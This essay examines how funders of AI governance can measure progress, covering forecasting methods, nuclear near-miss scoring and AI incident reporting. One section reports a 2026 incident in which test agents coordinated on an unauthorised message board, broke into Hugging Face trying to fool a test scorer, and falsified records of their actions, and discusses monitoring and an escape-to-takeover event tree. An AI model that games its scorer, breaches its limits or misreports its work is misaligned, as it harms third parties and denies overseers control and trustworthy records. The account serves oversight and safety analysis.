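Milestones are most convincing when people agree that reaching them is good. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) begins with an example. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the American foundations Carnegie and MacArthur funded a task force on the danger that its nuclear weapons would spread. Researchers presented their report to senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who sponsored a law that year to help the former Soviet states dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 the programme had eliminated 7,616 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles. Nobody can count the nuclear attacks this prevented, but few people doubt that a dismantled warhead is safer than one in a badly guarded store.

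For AI, Open Philanthropy said it had no equivalent of the warhead count. It struggled to identify "intermediate goals" that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome, and said it had no concrete list of them. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less hostile by making everyone richer, or it might leave too little time to develop safeguards.

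Open Philanthropy calls this sign uncertainty, because nobody knows whether reaching the goal would do good or harm. Its essay gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. On average, the grant produces 40 units, at $25,000 each. If 20 of those 60 percentage points are instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20 units and the cost of each doubles to $50,000, even though the chance of a big success hasn't changed. A funder who backs long shots can therefore tolerate many failures that do nothing, but far fewer that do harm.

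The testing law has the same problem. Once it passes, the chain gives it a 0.10 chance of making a dangerous model safe. Suppose the law could also backfire by pushing the riskiest work to a country with no testing, and that this would do as much harm as success would do good. If the chance of that is 0.05, passing the law is worth half of what the chain implies. At 0.10 it is worth nothing, and above 0.10 it does more harm than good on average. In every case the funder would mark the milestone as achieved. Lewars accepts this limit. He writes that if reasonable people disagree about whether slowing AI down is good, no monitoring plan will settle it, and that donors to this work take that risk.

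Open Philanthropy responded partly by paying for research into which goals would help, including Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which went to 229 people in late 2022 and drew 107 replies. The survey defined an intermediate goal as something more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. Asking experts is a sensible way to choose milestones when nothing better is available, but the experts haven't seen the outcome either, so even complete agreement among them would not test whether reaching those milestones reduces risk.

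The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still asks applicants to explain how their work would reduce risk. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, it asked whether a project had a plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risk and whether that strategy justified the planned activities. It also asked about the applicant's track record and judgement, the budget, and what could go wrong. The last question at least gives applicants a chance to say how a successful project might do harm. Staff weighed all this "holistically". The published criteria assign no points and don't mention dated milestones or probabilities, and most people who submitted the short first form could not expect feedback.

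That call closed in January 2026, when Coefficient Giving decided to put more staff time into finding gaps in the field. Another call, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, covers courses, events and groups that bring people into the field, and has no closing date. Applicants use its form to describe themselves, their organisation and the activities the money would pay for.

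In the governance call, Coefficient Giving said it typically gives a new grantee $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then considers renewing the grant once it has more evidence of success. By then, a campaign for a testing law might be able to point to a vote on the law, but probably not to any test results.

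## The case for forecasts of what an intervention would change

A funder who learns that a testing law has passed still doesn't know how much the law lowers the chance of catastrophe. Forecasters can estimate this directly. They estimate the chance of catastrophe as things stand, then estimate it again assuming that governments adopt the law at once and nothing else changes straight away. The difference is their estimate of how much the law would lower the chance.

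*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends that, for any policy whose effect nobody can observe, forecasters estimate the chance of an outcome and then the chance if the policy were adopted. For example, a forecaster could estimate the chance that a pandemic kills more than a million people in 2023, and then the chance if the United States immediately doubled its funding for the World Health Organization. A funder can use the answers to choose between grants before anyone has spent any money.

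### Why an ordinary conditional forecast misleads

The wording of a forecasting question matters a great deal. A conditional forecast is a probability for one event given that another happens. The gap between the risk given an AI treaty and the risk given no treaty may not equal the treaty's effect, because governments may be most likely to sign a treaty after a scare, when the risk is already high. A forecaster who believes that the treaty reduces risk could therefore still give a higher risk with the treaty than without it.

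Here is an invented example in which the treaty always cuts the risk by a fifth.

| | If there is a scare | If there is no scare |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this happening | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that governments sign the treaty | 60% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the treaty | 10% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the treaty | 8% | 0.8% |

Governments sign the treaty in 16% of possible futures, and three-quarters of those futures include a scare. With a treaty, the risk is 8% if there is a scare and 0.8% if there isn't, so the average risk is 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 0.8%, or 6.2%. Fewer than one in ten of the futures without a treaty include a scare, so the average risk there is only about 1.9%. Anyone who mistook this difference for the treaty's effect would conclude that the treaty more than triples the risk, even though it reduces it.

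Karger and colleagues make the same point about face masks. A government is more likely to require them when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths in the futures with a mask rule. Asking about immediate adoption removes the problem, because the forecaster no longer has to imagine what led to the policy. If governments signed the treaty today, the risk would be 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 0.8%, or 2.24%. The current risk is 2.55%, so signing now would reduce it by 0.31 percentage points.

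The baseline of 2.55% includes some chance that governments sign later. If they were certain never to sign, the risk would be 2.8% and the treaty would look almost twice as valuable. The smaller estimate of the treaty's value is usually the right one for a funder, who shouldn't take credit for a treaty that might have been signed anyway.

The same distinction applies to grants. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to an automated forecasting tool, directs users to a separate function when they control the condition, such as the amount of funding a project gets.

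### From a policy to a grant

Funders can only make it more likely that others will sign a treaty, so they also need a forecast of how much their money would increase that likelihood.

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045, and how much each of six policies would change that chance. They also estimated how likely governments were to adopt each policy, with and without $500 million spent on getting it adopted.

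Going by the median answers, the two most popular policies were a secure communications network linking the leaders of nuclear-armed states, and "failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its weapons could be used by accident.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Network: cut in that risk | 25% | 15% |
| Network: chance of adoption, without and with the money | 15%, 25% | 10%, 18% |
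| Reviews: cut in that risk | 20% | 10% |
| Reviews: chance of adoption, without and with the money | 15%, 30% | 7%, 10% |

If we treat the answers as causal effects, multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of how much the spending would reduce the risk. On the experts' figures, $500 million spent on failsafe reviews lowers the risk by 5% × 20% × 15%, or 0.15 percentage points. On the superforecasters' figures, it lowers the risk by 1% × 10% × 3%, or 0.003 percentage points, which is one-fiftieth as much. The two groups' figures also rank the options differently, with the reviews the better buy for the experts and the network the better buy for the superforecasters.

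A funder can at least see where this disagreement comes from. The experts' figure is five times higher for the risk, twice as high for the effect of the reviews, and five times higher for how much the money helps. The last is the easiest to investigate, because the survey covered government decisions within three years, and whether a government adopts a policy can be observed.

### Scoring a forecast that no event can settle

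In an ordinary forecasting tournament, organisers reward accuracy with something like a Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. This gives forecasters a reason to work hard and report what they believe. Nobody can use such a score to judge a forecast of how much a treaty would reduce extinction risk.

Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts in place of the outcome. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and splits them into two teams that don't communicate. Everyone forecasts the same quantity. The organiser then pays each person based on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median, with smaller distances earning more.

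Karger and colleagues explain the incentive with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If all three answer zero, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone, so this is an equilibrium, as is all three answering 100 million or 500 million.

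Now suppose Anna always does the modelling, and the others know that at least one person will. Bob and Charlie can win only by doing it too, so the lazy equilibria disappear. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. Without someone like Anna, zero could also be a Schelling point.

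This argument also assumes that diligent forecasters expect each other to reach the same answer. That is doubtful for AI, where they disagree widely about the risk.

Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. Each forecaster does some research and gets a signal θᵢ, which is the true value θ plus random error. More effort makes the error smaller but costs more. She cares about the squared distance between her forecast and the truth, with weight α, and the prize makes her care about the squared distance between her forecast and the others' average f̄, with weight π. Her best forecast is:

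f = (α × E[θ | θᵢ] + π × E[f̄ | θᵢ]) / (α + π)

Given her signal, E[θ | θᵢ] is her best estimate of the truth and E[f̄ | θᵢ] is her best estimate of the others' average. If everyone's signals are unbiased, both estimates equal θᵢ, so she does best by reporting her signal honestly. A larger prize also makes extra research worthwhile.

If she thinks the others are too optimistic, her two estimates differ, and a larger prize pulls her forecast towards their mistake. Karger and colleagues answer that people with strong records are less likely to be biased. They have remedies for three other problems too:

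- **Private information.** A forecaster who has read an obscure article may ignore it, because the other team won't know about it. Large teams help. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.
- **Laziness.** Organisers can require visible contributions to team discussions and have outside judges rate people's reasoning.
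- **Cheating.** Friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers, so organisers should keep the teams anonymous or use more than two.

The remedy for private information works only if the other team can find that information. An employee who knows an AI company's unpublished test results would still do better to ignore them, however large that team was.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose using the method for extinction, because forecasters would learn within days how well they had predicted the other team. They call such scores a "silver standard" and treat them as imperfect proxies for accuracy. They would also ask forecasters ordinary long-range questions alongside the reciprocal ones, so that researchers could eventually compare the two.

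### Two experiments

Karger and colleagues first tried reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, 1,284 people (after exclusions) forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. In one group, they promised $100 to the five people with the best Brier scores. In the reciprocal scoring group, they promised $100 to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a superforecaster panel. In the control group, five people won $100 by lottery, regardless of accuracy.

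The researchers scored each person by squared error, on a scale where the control group averages zero and lower is better. A few wild guesses raise that average, so the typical control group member scores below zero.

| Group | Median error score | Median time on the survey |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against the outcome | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
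| The superforecasters themselves | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

People scored against the superforecasters did about as well as people scored against the outcome, and both groups did better than the control group. On a second measure, which also counted how well people judged the range of likely values, those scored against the outcome did slightly better (−0.61 versus −0.51).

This is good evidence that people will make an honest effort when the target is a panel they trust, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, because past figures were available for these questions and the answers were only weeks away. The superforecasters were also competing for the best Brier scores, so they had a reason to match the real outcome. A panel forecasting the effect of an AI treaty would have only other forecasters to match.

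The second study was closer to what a funder needs. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19. They estimated deaths under the status quo and under each of 13 policies or policy bundles, assuming it was adopted immediately nationwide.

The forecasters expected a bundle of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives in 2020, about 48,000. Their separate estimates for these three policies add up to about 65,000, so they expected the benefits to overlap. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to save no lives that year. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

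But they badly underestimated the number of deaths. Their median forecasts were 280,000 for 2020 and 110,000 for 2021, while about 379,000 people died in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. So two teams can agree on which policies would help most and still be far too optimistic about how bad the problem will be.

Nobody could observe the policies' true effects, so Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research. The forecasters had put a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom, and Sharma and colleagues later found that similar bans did little in 114 areas of Europe. Other studies also found relatively weak evidence for contact tracing. But the forecasters had ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several studies found little evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter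 than most real ones. That may be right, but the definitions are so loose that it is hard to say what result would have counted against the forecasters.

After the tournament, 19 participants answered an anonymous survey. Seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, typically by about 15%. Seven also said they had used their own team's median to predict the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Some of the agreement between the teams may therefore have come from participants trying to score well.

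### Forecasts about AI

Researchers have asked many conditional questions about AI, but few of the answers estimate how a grant or policy would change the risk of extinction.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for events that would change people's forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned the answers into 75 questions about events that could happen sooner. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues combined the two estimates into the "value of information", the amount a person expects their forecast to shift on learning the answer. An event that would greatly raise the forecast but almost certainly won't happen therefore has a low value of information.

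Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Knowing the answer to the most informative question of all, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, would remove about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction.

These events are better suited to a list of warning signs than to a list of things to fund, because McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links to be causal. One event is a developer having to disable an AI system that has started seeking power. Forecasters who saw this would probably raise their estimate of the risk, but a funder wouldn't make anyone safer by discouraging developers from disabling such systems.

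Metaculus, a forecasting platform, did ask about policies at a two-day workshop in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a pause in advanced AI development. About 20 forecasters and specialists sketched four versions of the world in 2030, picked out developments that might lead to each, and forecast how government policies and agreements between AI companies would affect those developments.

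For policies on computer hardware, the forecasts put the chance of more than ten developers being at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51% and 68%. This difference is an effect on a proxy, so a funder would still need to know how much danger each extra developer adds. Only five or six people answered a typical question, and Metaculus gave the forecasts "low to moderate resilience", meaning that further thought or evidence could easily change them.

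Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* comes closer to measuring how a policy would change the chance of a catastrophe, though one much smaller than extinction. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. This rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

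In a world where AI has this ability, the safeguards would therefore reduce the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. To value a grant for them today, a funder would have to multiply that reduction by the chance that AI gains the ability, and by how much the grant makes the safeguards more likely.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth round, from May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI develops up to 2030.

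| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The forecasts are conditional on the speed of AI progress, so they don't directly estimate what any grant would do. A funder also can't treat the eight-point gap by 2100 as the value of slowing AI down. Fierce competition between companies, for example, could cause both rapid progress and careless safety work, and a policy that slowed progress without reducing competition might achieve much less. Forecasters did write that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, but the figures don't show how much of the gap this explains.

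LEAP also forecasts whether some policies will be adopted. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. A group campaigning for restrictions could use the 50% as a baseline for a milestone, but would need another forecast of how much a restriction would reduce the risk.

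An earlier LEAP report mistakenly stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. As titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description when asked in 2030.

The answers to these two questions can differ considerably. In titotal's example, someone thinks rapid progress is 23% likely and expects most, but not all, of the panel to judge it correctly. Even if progress is slow, a few panelists will call it rapid, so this person should predict that 35% of the panel will choose "rapid". Many respondents may have given their own probability instead, as at least one superforecaster admitted doing, and nobody can now tell which question each person answered.

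The institute corrected the report's wording. It defended the question because people may disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. It also said the mistake had no large effect on the report's findings, and titotal accepted that the other results could stand. But the missing probability matters for extinction risk, because a funder needs to know how likely slow and rapid progress each are to combine the forecasts for them into one overall risk. titotal suggests asking people directly for their own probability and adding a separate question that researchers can score.

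### How small an effect a panel can detect

Most grants would change the risk by much less than a shift from slow to rapid AI progress would. Suppose a policy lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, and forecasters' individual estimates of its effect have a standard deviation of 2 points. With a panel of 24 forecasters, about as many as in the COVID-19 tournament, the standard error of the average is 2/√24, or about 0.4 points, which is twice the effect. Even if the forecasters are right on average, nearly a third of such panels would conclude that the policy increases the risk.

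A larger panel would help. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this effect from zero at the usual 5% significance level, an organiser would need about (1.96 + 0.842)² × (2/0.2)², or 785 forecasters. This assumes that each person estimates the risk both with and without the policy. If separate groups made the two estimates, disagreement about the overall level of risk would obscure the effect.

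But a larger panel reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. If everyone's estimate is also off by the same amount b, the expected squared error of the average is b² + σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation and n is the number of forecasters. With a shared bias of 0.3 points, the typical error is 0.5 points for 24 people and 0.3 points for 2,400. The larger panel's standard error would be only 0.04 points, so its estimate would look very precise while being wrong by more than the whole effect of the policy.

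*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a case in which a randomised trial revealed such an error. The median forecast among 77 forecasters was that access to AI would raise the share of novices who completed three laboratory tasks from 12% to 27%. In the trial, 6.6% succeeded without AI and 5.2% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reciprocal scoring would not have corrected this mistake, because forecasters who expected others to overestimate the effect would have scored better by overestimating it too.

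## The case for learning from near misses and smaller harms

Forecasters learned from a trial that they had overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Nobody can run a trial on extinction, but safety engineers study smaller failures, which are much more common, to check their beliefs about disasters they have rarely or never seen.

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) examined how organisations learn from very few events. Organisations can study each event in more depth, and they can study what almost happened. An airline that has had several near collisions but no collisions knows more about its danger than its clean record shows. Near misses are hard to interpret, though, because each is evidence both that the danger is real and that the crew could handle it. March and colleagues also distinguish between agreeing on what an event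 means and being right about it.

### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has quantified near misses since 1979, the year a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme looks for precursors, smaller events that share part of the path to a catastrophe, in this case core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure, which can be summarised in five steps.

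1. Plants must report failures of safety functions to the NRC. Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory screen the reports and discard about 85% of them.
2. An analyst maps each remaining event onto an event tree. This is a diagram that starts with a problem, such as losing power from the grid, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Every path ends in either a safe core or a damaged one.
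3. The analyst marks the systems that really failed as failed, gives the others their usual chance of failing, and calculates the chance of core damage. The calculation includes the crew's chance of fixing things in time.
4. The NRC classifies the event. A chance of at least one in a million generally makes it a precursor, one in 10,000 an important precursor, and one in 1,000 a significant one.
5. To estimate the rate for the whole industry, analysts add up the chances and divide by the number of reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year).

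Suppose a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's grid power, but its backup generators start. The generators had a 0.02 chance of failing, and if they had failed, the crew would have had a 0.05 chance of not restoring power before the fuel overheated. The storm's score is therefore 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001, which is the chance that it would have led to overheated fuel.

At another plant nothing dramatic happens, but a monthly test shows that a generator has been broken since the last one. There was a 0.002 chance of losing grid power during that month, and the broken generator would have raised the chance of core damage by 0.05. This event scores 0.002 × 0.05, or 0.0001. A faulty pump at a third plant scores 0.00005. If these are the only precursors in 100 reactor-years, the estimated rate of core damage is:

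(0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00005) / 100 = 0.0000115 per reactor-year

That is about one accident in 87,000 reactor-years. A record of 100 reactor-years without an accident would, by itself, rule out only rates above about 3% a year.

The extra precision comes from the event tree, so the estimate is only as accurate as the tree. The storm contributes 87% of the total. If the crew's chance of failing were 0.5, the total would be almost nine times as high, and the 100 safe years would not help us decide between the two figures.

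### The disputed estimate for 1969–79

*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) presented the programme's first major results. According to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004), the study examined about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors and estimated 2.3 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactors operating, that rate would mean roughly one accident every four years. The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had estimated about one per 20,000 reactor-years, a rate about 46 times lower.

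An NRC memo from October 1983 called the report controversial because its estimate was so high. The nuclear industry's safety institute assembled a team to review it. Another review, Basin, Erdmann and colleagues' *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (1983), came from Science Applications, the company that employed Minarick and Kukielka.

There were good reasons to doubt the figure. Three events dominated it, so changing the score of any one would noticeably change the industry's estimated risk. Three Mile Island counts as 1 because the core was damaged. The other two were a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California, scored at 0.3 on the NRC's current list, and a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, scored at 0.4. The event trees were also crude. Sattison writes that the early models made only very rough distinctions between plants.

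Still, one real accident in the 400-odd reactor-years of that period gives a similar rate without any event tree. One accident is a tiny sample, but it should have worried anyone confident in the much lower figure.

For 1980 and 1981 the estimate fell to 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years, about a fourteenth of the earlier rate. Sattison attributes the drop to more reliable systems, added protection and fewer linked failures. A funder would like evidence like this because it suggests within two years that the changes after Three Mile Island were working. But luck alone could easily produce two years without another event like Browns Ferry. Sattison also warns against reading overall risk trends from the programme's reports, because the NRC kept changing its screening rules and models.

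### What the programme is good for now

Nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Analysts studied 24 of the events and found nine precursors. They added a tenth from an inspection, because the plant had not filed an event report for it. The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 are the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began.

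The NRC sends its analyses to the plants, uses the results to correct its risk models, and reports significant precursors to Congress. The most recent significant precursor on its list, which runs through 2024, was in 2002, when inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found damage to the lid of the reactor vessel, among other faults.

The annual report finds no upward trend in precursors and concludes that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight are effective. That conclusion is too strong. Two of the 74 events account for about 65% of the decade's precursor risk, so one more or one fewer event of that size would have changed the total a lot. With so few events, the trend tests could also miss a real change.

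The details are more useful than the total. Emergency generators caused 16 precursors in three years, which ties the programme's record. A regulator can act on that without knowing the exact chance of a meltdown.

### What pilots add

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

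The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System with NASA in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing them. If someone unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

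Confidential reports can explain why people made the mistakes that led to a near miss. Instruments can show that a plane descended too early, but only the pilot can explain why the instruction was easy to misread. Pilots are more willing to do so if their employer and the regulator won't find out who they are.

People choose whether to report near misses, so the number of reports doesn't measure how often they happen. Suppose there are 1,000 near misses one year and staff report 40% of them, then the next year the number of reports falls from 400 to 300. Near misses have fallen to 750 if staff still report 40% of them, but have risen to 1,500 if staff have become nervous and report only 20%.

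Telling these apart requires a count that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report. Radar can record planes that fly too close together. The NRC keeps inspectors at every nuclear plant, and Sattison calls compliance with its reporting rules "virtually absolute", partly because the penalties are severe. A funder who pays for safer reporting channels should expect the number of reports to rise at first, and would be wrong to treat that as failure.

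### Reporting on AI

Two public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), draw mainly on news stories. They are useful for harms the public can see, such as fraud with faked voices, but a near miss inside an AI company won't appear unless somebody talks about it. The number of recorded incidents can also rise simply because reporters become more interested in AI.

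California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The law lists four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after a developer loses control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Only the fourth covers near misses. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

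The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It defines serious incidents mostly by the harm they cause, such as death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

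Nuclear plants must report problems much earlier in the chain of events. The NRC learns when a generator fails a test, even if nobody needed the generator at the time, and analyses the failure if it added a one-in-a-million chance of core damage. If California's definition applied to reactors, the NRC would hear about few of the events it now learns from.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that can take actions on a computer, such as running programs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a hacking test without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI had intended them to work separately and without internet access.

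OpenAI also let an outside team investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

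| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| July 4–8 | Agents' activity crashes an internal service, and OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 10–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
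| July 19 | An OpenAI security alert leads staff to the agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an AI system that sorts its security alerts. The company found that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

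The two later accounts stress different motives. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues found that agents already had a way to produce the answers, and that most of the attack was an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. In their written reasoning, agents assumed the scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. The scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

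Hiding the answers better would do little about agents that already have them. Many of these agents had tasks that seem to have been impossible, and OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising such tasks and stopping safely.

OpenAI also locked away the main model involved, paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is false. Hugging Face closed the security holes the agents had used, replaced the exposed credentials and improved its own alerts.

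OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the incident isn't a fair test of how they would handle a new one.

The outside investigation had limits too. The team spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on July 7 to 13, which left out the period when the agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI didn't pay for the work, but it could remove non-public information from the report. The team found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it checked, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions, though only on a small scale. An incident programme that relies on such records would have to check them against other evidence.

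SB 53 may not require a report of an incident like this. Nobody was hurt, so only the clause on deception could apply. Lawyers could argue over whether a hacking test was "designed to elicit" the behaviour, and over how much the incident raised the risk of catastrophe.

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

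### Trying the nuclear calculation on AI

An analyst could complete some of the NRC's steps for the Hugging Face incident.

| Step | Is it possible? |
|---|---|
| Screen the event | Yes, because the companies and investigators have published detailed accounts |
| Map it onto an event tree | Only roughly, because experts have no agreed tree |
| Calculate the chance of catastrophe | No, because the later branches have no data behind them |
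| Classify it | By comparison with other incidents, but not by probability |
| Add up the industry's risk | No, because there is no full list of incidents and no agreed unit like the reactor-year |

A simple tree might have four branches: agents escape their restrictions, the developer fails to notice in time, the agents gain control of computers that nobody can take back, and they cause an existential catastrophe. The first two happened in July, so the analyst would set both probabilities to 1, as the NRC does for equipment that failed.

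OpenAI has some evidence about how to make the first branch less likely. In a test it built after the incident, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software controls could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Researchers could collect similar figures for detection.

Nobody has comparable data for the last two branches. One analyst might give each a 1% chance, which makes the incident's score 0.0001. Another might agree about everything that happened in July but choose 20% and 25%, which makes the score 0.05, or 500 times higher. By the NRC's thresholds, the first score makes the incident an important precursor, while the second is 50 times the minimum for a significant precursor.

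Sattison writes that a precursor programme needs risk models mature enough that people trust them to include the possible paths to an accident. Engineers had a detailed study of reactor accidents before the NRC began scoring precursors. AI researchers have no equivalent, and even an event tree they agreed on could be wrong.

Adding up the risk would be hard even with a good tree, because AI models change much faster than reactors do. AI companies also don't publish how many agents they run, so an outsider can't tell whether ten incidents in a year is a high rate.

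AI safety researchers could simplify the problem by choosing an endpoint that comes before extinction. The NRC's programme stops at core damage and doesn't try to calculate how many people would die. An AI programme could stop at agents running where their developer can't shut them down, which would leave out the most speculative steps, those from that point to extinction. Researchers could then run exercises to estimate how often agents reach that endpoint. A funder would still have to judge how likely it is to lead to extinction.

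Funders can act on the incident even without a probability. OpenAI staff saw the first signs about six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant they were. A grant for better detection alone wouldn't have fixed that, because somebody had already noticed. OpenAI also needed clear rules about whom to tell and who could stop the tests, and it says it is now writing them.

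## The case for tracing how a result came about

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in started from a known event and used messages and logs to work out what had led to it. Professional evaluators do the same with results that funders want, such as a new law. They can't observe whether the law would have passed without the grant, but a campaign that helped pass it should have left traces, such as dated drafts, emails and people who remember changing their minds.

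### Mayne's six steps

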